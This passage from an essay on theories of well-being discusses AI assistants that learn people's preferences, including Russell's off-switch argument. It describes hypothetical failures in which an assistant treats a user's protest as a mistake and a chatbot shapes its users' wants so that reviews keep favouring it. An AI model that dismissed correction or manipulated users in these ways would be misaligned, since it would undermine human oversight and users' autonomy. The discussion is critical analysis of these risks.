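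Sen refuses to endorse a single list of capabilities that theorists have drawn up without public discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has never explained in detail how that discussion should work. The philosopher Morten Byskov has counted at least 14 methods that researchers use to select capabilities, so anyone who wants to "let people decide" still has to specify how.

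Weighting the capabilities causes more trouble. Suppose a district can afford either a clinic that would bring 300 people up to the minimum for health or a school that would bring 400 up to the minimum for thought. Nussbaum's ban on trade-offs rules out saying that one shortfall doesn't matter, but the district still has to choose. It could hold a vote. It could also weight each capability by its contribution to life satisfaction, but that would make happiness the target again. Sen accepted in 1979 that weighting was a serious problem and that any answer would depend partly on the culture.

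So the original problem returns, though in a milder form. Whoever writes the list has to decide whether being able to read matters, but not whether a person should read novels or the Koran. If they give reading slightly too much weight, people can still use their other opportunities to live as they like. People would lose that freedom if someone wrongly built a rule around pleasure and put everyone in the experience machine.

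Providing opportunities is a sensible aim for a government, but it is a weaker guide to advising one person. Training as a doctor, marrying and having children all rule out other ways of living, and people often value them partly because they are commitments. A helper who tried to keep as many options open as possible would discourage all three, so a friend who is asked "Should I marry him?" needs some other basis for an answer.

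### Relieving misery first

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, whereas there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. In a 1947 lecture he added a practical reason for starting with misery, which was that people can agree fairly easily on which evils are intolerable but not on what an ideal society would be like.

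This view has some merit. Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists disagree about the experience machine, but they all think that a person in pointless agony is doing badly. Their agreement doesn't cover everything bad, though, since they disagree about whether the woman whose friends secretly deceive her is any worse off. People also don't always put avoiding unpleasant feelings first in their own lives. When Americans chose between options for the next four years of their lives, they gave much less weight to not feeling anxious than to the freedom to choose. Ordinary anxiety is far from agony, so this finding counts only against extending the priority to milder kinds of misery.

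Many people also choose hardship. Suppose a climber expects 6 units of pain from cold and exhaustion and 10 units of pleasure from the climb and the memory of it. If pain and pleasure count equally, she gains 4. If each unit of pain counts twice, she loses 2 and should stay at home. If preventing pain always comes first, she should stay at home however much pleasure she expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice, which means travelling to dangerous places without a steady income. She may be worse off, but she would still be angry with anyone who stopped her.

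People can choose something without choosing the misery that comes with it, which complicates the obvious repair of counting only suffering that people have not chosen. That repair would leave alone the climber, the activist and the person who is fasting. But a man may choose to stay in a job he hates because his children need the money, and still be very glad of a better one. A woman may accept constant pain because everyone has told her since childhood that it is a wife's lot. As with other adaptive preferences, a helper would need to know what alternatives she had.

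In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that if reducing suffering were the only aim, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly ought to use it, since that would prevent all future suffering. Permanently sedating everyone would achieve the aim almost as well. A defender can avoid these results by giving suffering extra weight instead of absolute priority, so that the loss of everything good in people's lives also counts. But then somebody has to decide how much pleasure, friendship or knowledge makes up for how much pain, which is the kind of decision people had hoped to avoid by starting with suffering.

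Popper's better answer for governments was that the state should fight poverty, disease and injustice, and people should pursue happiness privately, with their friends. A government that follows this advice neglects positive goods but does not stop others from providing them. But the advice does not help friends make each other happy, or help an assistant plan a birthday party.

### A helper who is unsure what you want

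Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what those are. It would treat what people say and do as evidence of those preferences. Its uncertainty would give it a reason to ask people what they want.

Suppose the woman choosing between the part-time job, the hospice and the bakery has an assistant that can accept job offers for her. The hospice wants an answer today. The assistant estimates a 70 per cent chance that she would be pleased if it accepted, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that she would be horrified, which would be worth −15. Declining is worth 0. Interrupting her at work to ask would reduce the value of the outcome by 1, and we assume for now that her answer would be right.

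| | 70% sure she wants the job | 95% sure she wants the job |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Accept without asking | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 6 | 8.5 |

If there is a 70 per cent chance that she wants the job, accepting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. If the assistant asks first, it accepts only when she wants the job, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. In general, if *p* is the probability that she wants the job, asking avoids an expected loss of 15(1 − *p*) but reduces the value by 1. The assistant should therefore ask unless it is more than about 93 per cent sure that she wants the job, or almost certain that she doesn't.

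She may answer by mistake, or her answer may depend on how the assistant words the question. If she gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, asking is worth 3.7, which is still better than accepting straight away. At 30 per cent, asking is worth 2.55, so it is hardly worth interrupting her.

Russell and his colleagues have used similar reasoning to argue that a machine that is uncertain of its goal should let people switch it off. When someone reaches for the switch, the machine learns that it is probably about to do something they don't want. A machine that was certain of its goal would learn nothing from this, so it wouldn't have this reason to let them.

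This is an improvement on a machine that starts with a fixed score, but the machine is cautious only while it is uncertain about the goals. In 2018 the researcher Ryan Carey showed that this caution can disappear too early if the designers are wrong about which goals are possible. Suppose the designers of an assistant assume that people choose jobs only for pay and sleep. After watching the woman make hundreds of decisions, the assistant may be nearly certain how much sleep she would give up for $1,000. If she then protests that she wants to work at the hospice because the work matters, it will treat her protest as a mistake.

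The machine also needs assumptions about how people make mistakes. A common model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss in detail, makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to

e^(*β* E[*U*(*c*)]),

where E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of the choice and *β* measures how reliably the person picks what is better for her. If *β* is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost never errs. Suppose dancing is worth 1 to her, staying in is worth 0 and *β* is 1. She will go dancing about 73 per cent of the time. But if dancing is worth −1 and *β* is −1, meaning that she tends to choose what is worse for her, the model also predicts 73 per cent. Only the product of *β* and *U* affects her choices, so her choices alone can't show whether she likes dancing or keeps doing something that makes her miserable.

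Nobody believes that people are perverse in everything they do, and in practice designers assume that *β* is positive. For an addict, though, that assumption may be wrong about the choice that matters most. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown that even preferring simpler explanations does not solve the general problem, so designers have to tell the machine something about human weakness that it cannot learn by watching people.

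The simplest versions of the method also assume that there is one set of preferences to find, and that it stays the same while the machine looks for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have relaxed this a little by allowing for people who are still discovering what they like. That covers a student who takes up the violin and finds she hates practising, but not the lawyer whose values changed between 25 and 45, because he was not mistaken at 25. If he told his assistant eighteen times in his twenties that his career came first, and has said the opposite only twice since, an assistant that counts all his answers equally will still rank his career first.

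The machine could give a person's old answers less weight, but its designers would then have to choose how fast it forgets. The faster it forgets, the more easily it would mistake a bad week for a new set of values. And if the machine can influence his answers, being unsure of them does not remove its incentive to make him easier to please. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that Russell lists changing preferences among the difficulties for his own approach.

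### Standards for the helper

A good librarian has to find the right book, keep the reader's borrowing private and not pretend to have read things she hasn't. She can do this without a theory of what makes a reader's life go well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest judging AI systems in the same way, by standards that suit their role. A system with a narrow task would have standards for that task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance.

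They describe a good assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that what it has learned in one part of her life applies to another. When she faces a hard choice, such as between philosophy and law, it helps her understand the options without claiming to know which is better. It lets her values develop without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might try to calm someone who wants revenge and would refuse to help him hurt anybody.

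Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think companies already do something similar, although the companies describe it as satisfying preferences. People who rate a chatbot's replies during training often judge whether a reply meets a standard, such as being truthful or harmless. Their ratings are evidence about that standard, and the raters may not want the reply themselves.

This approach can treat Bob and Diana differently even though their numbers were identical. Diana's helper is a personal trainer, whose job includes getting reluctant people to exercise, whereas nobody gave Bob's system the job of converting him. The standards can also stay the same while a person's preferences change, and checking whether an assistant lied is often easier than checking whether it improved someone's life.

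OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, has moved some way in this direction. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to what people intend and respect for their ability to decide for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. For example, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), if a user once said she wanted predictable hours, a model comparing job offers for her may assume she still does, as long as it tells her so and lets her correct it.

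Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition would give a machine a much larger role. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully follow the spec.

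In one difficult case, a user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with her first. If she asks for one "even though I told you not to", it should order the cake. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly than that. A smoker who has just decided to quit might agree with him, but might change his mind by the next morning.

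The main weakness of role-based standards is that they depend mostly on words like "manipulate". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to permit acceptable changes in a person's values and avoid unacceptable ones, but they accept that telling these apart is hard. People agree about many clear cases, such as lying to Bob, but they agree less about a chatbot that mentions the pleasures of marriage before the regrets without ever lying.

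Roles can also have bad standards. In a 1961 survey of American doctors, about 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Many saw this as part of caring for their patients. By the late 1970s, 97 per cent of doctors in a similar survey preferred to tell them. If a medical assistant built in 1961 had correctly followed the profession's standards, it would have withheld cancer diagnoses from patients.

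Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, and they do not think a majority should always win. For instance, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the writers of those stories could reasonably have a veto. This seems fairer than letting a company decide alone, but someone still has to decide who has a stake, who gets a veto and when to reopen the negotiations.

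### Does revision need a fixed rule of its own?

A critic can object that all these proposals still rely on a fixed rule, which now governs how goals are revised. Nussbaum's list is open to revision, but that leaves unsettled who may revise it and how. In the Model Spec, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same person, so the instructions Bob gave after becoming a conspiracy theorist would replace those he gave before. A mistake in the rule for revision is permanent if that rule can never change. If it can change, there must be a further rule for changing it, which raises the same problem.

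The best reply is that a rule can be fixed for now and revised later. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people's knowledge to a ship that sailors must rebuild at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can't take the whole ship apart at once. In the same way, a country might use its voting system to change which capabilities it guarantees, and years later use what it had learned about those capabilities to argue for a different voting system. At each stage it relies on something it isn't questioning at the time, so it doesn't need a final, foundational rule that everyone must get right at the start.

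The reply has a limit, because some changes make later changes impossible. A majority can vote to abolish elections, and a person can enter a machine that makes her forget life outside it. Anyone who wants goals to stay open to revision therefore has a reason to protect the means of revising them, for example by making such decisions slower or reversible. That protection is a fixed commitment, or nearly one. People with very different views of well-being could accept it, since each might hope to persuade the others later. But it isn't neutral, because a hedonist who was certain that the experience machine was best for everyone would see no point in letting people leave it.

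Even without an infinite regress, revision can do more harm than good. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the rule a government adopts is badly wrong, and that it will use the rule for 40 years. If it never reviews the rule, it can expect 16 years under a bad one. Now suppose it reviews the rule every five years, and each review replaces a bad rule with a good one half the time but replaces a good rule with a bad one a tenth of the time. The expected number of bad years falls to about 8.6. If the reviews replace a good rule with a bad one a third of the time, the expected number is 16, the same as with no reviews.

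Above all, reviews therefore need to correct mistakes more often than they introduce them, and whether they do depends partly on timing. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) want designers who measure a system's effect on well-being to keep asking whether they are still measuring the right thing. They also warn that well-being changes slowly while AI systems adapt fast. A weekly review would mostly respond to noise.

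Whether revision works also depends on who does the reviewing. If a chatbot has spent five years shaping what its users want, those users will tend to vote in its favor, and a bad rule may survive every review. It would help to include people who have not used the chatbot, and to keep a record of what users said they wanted before they started.
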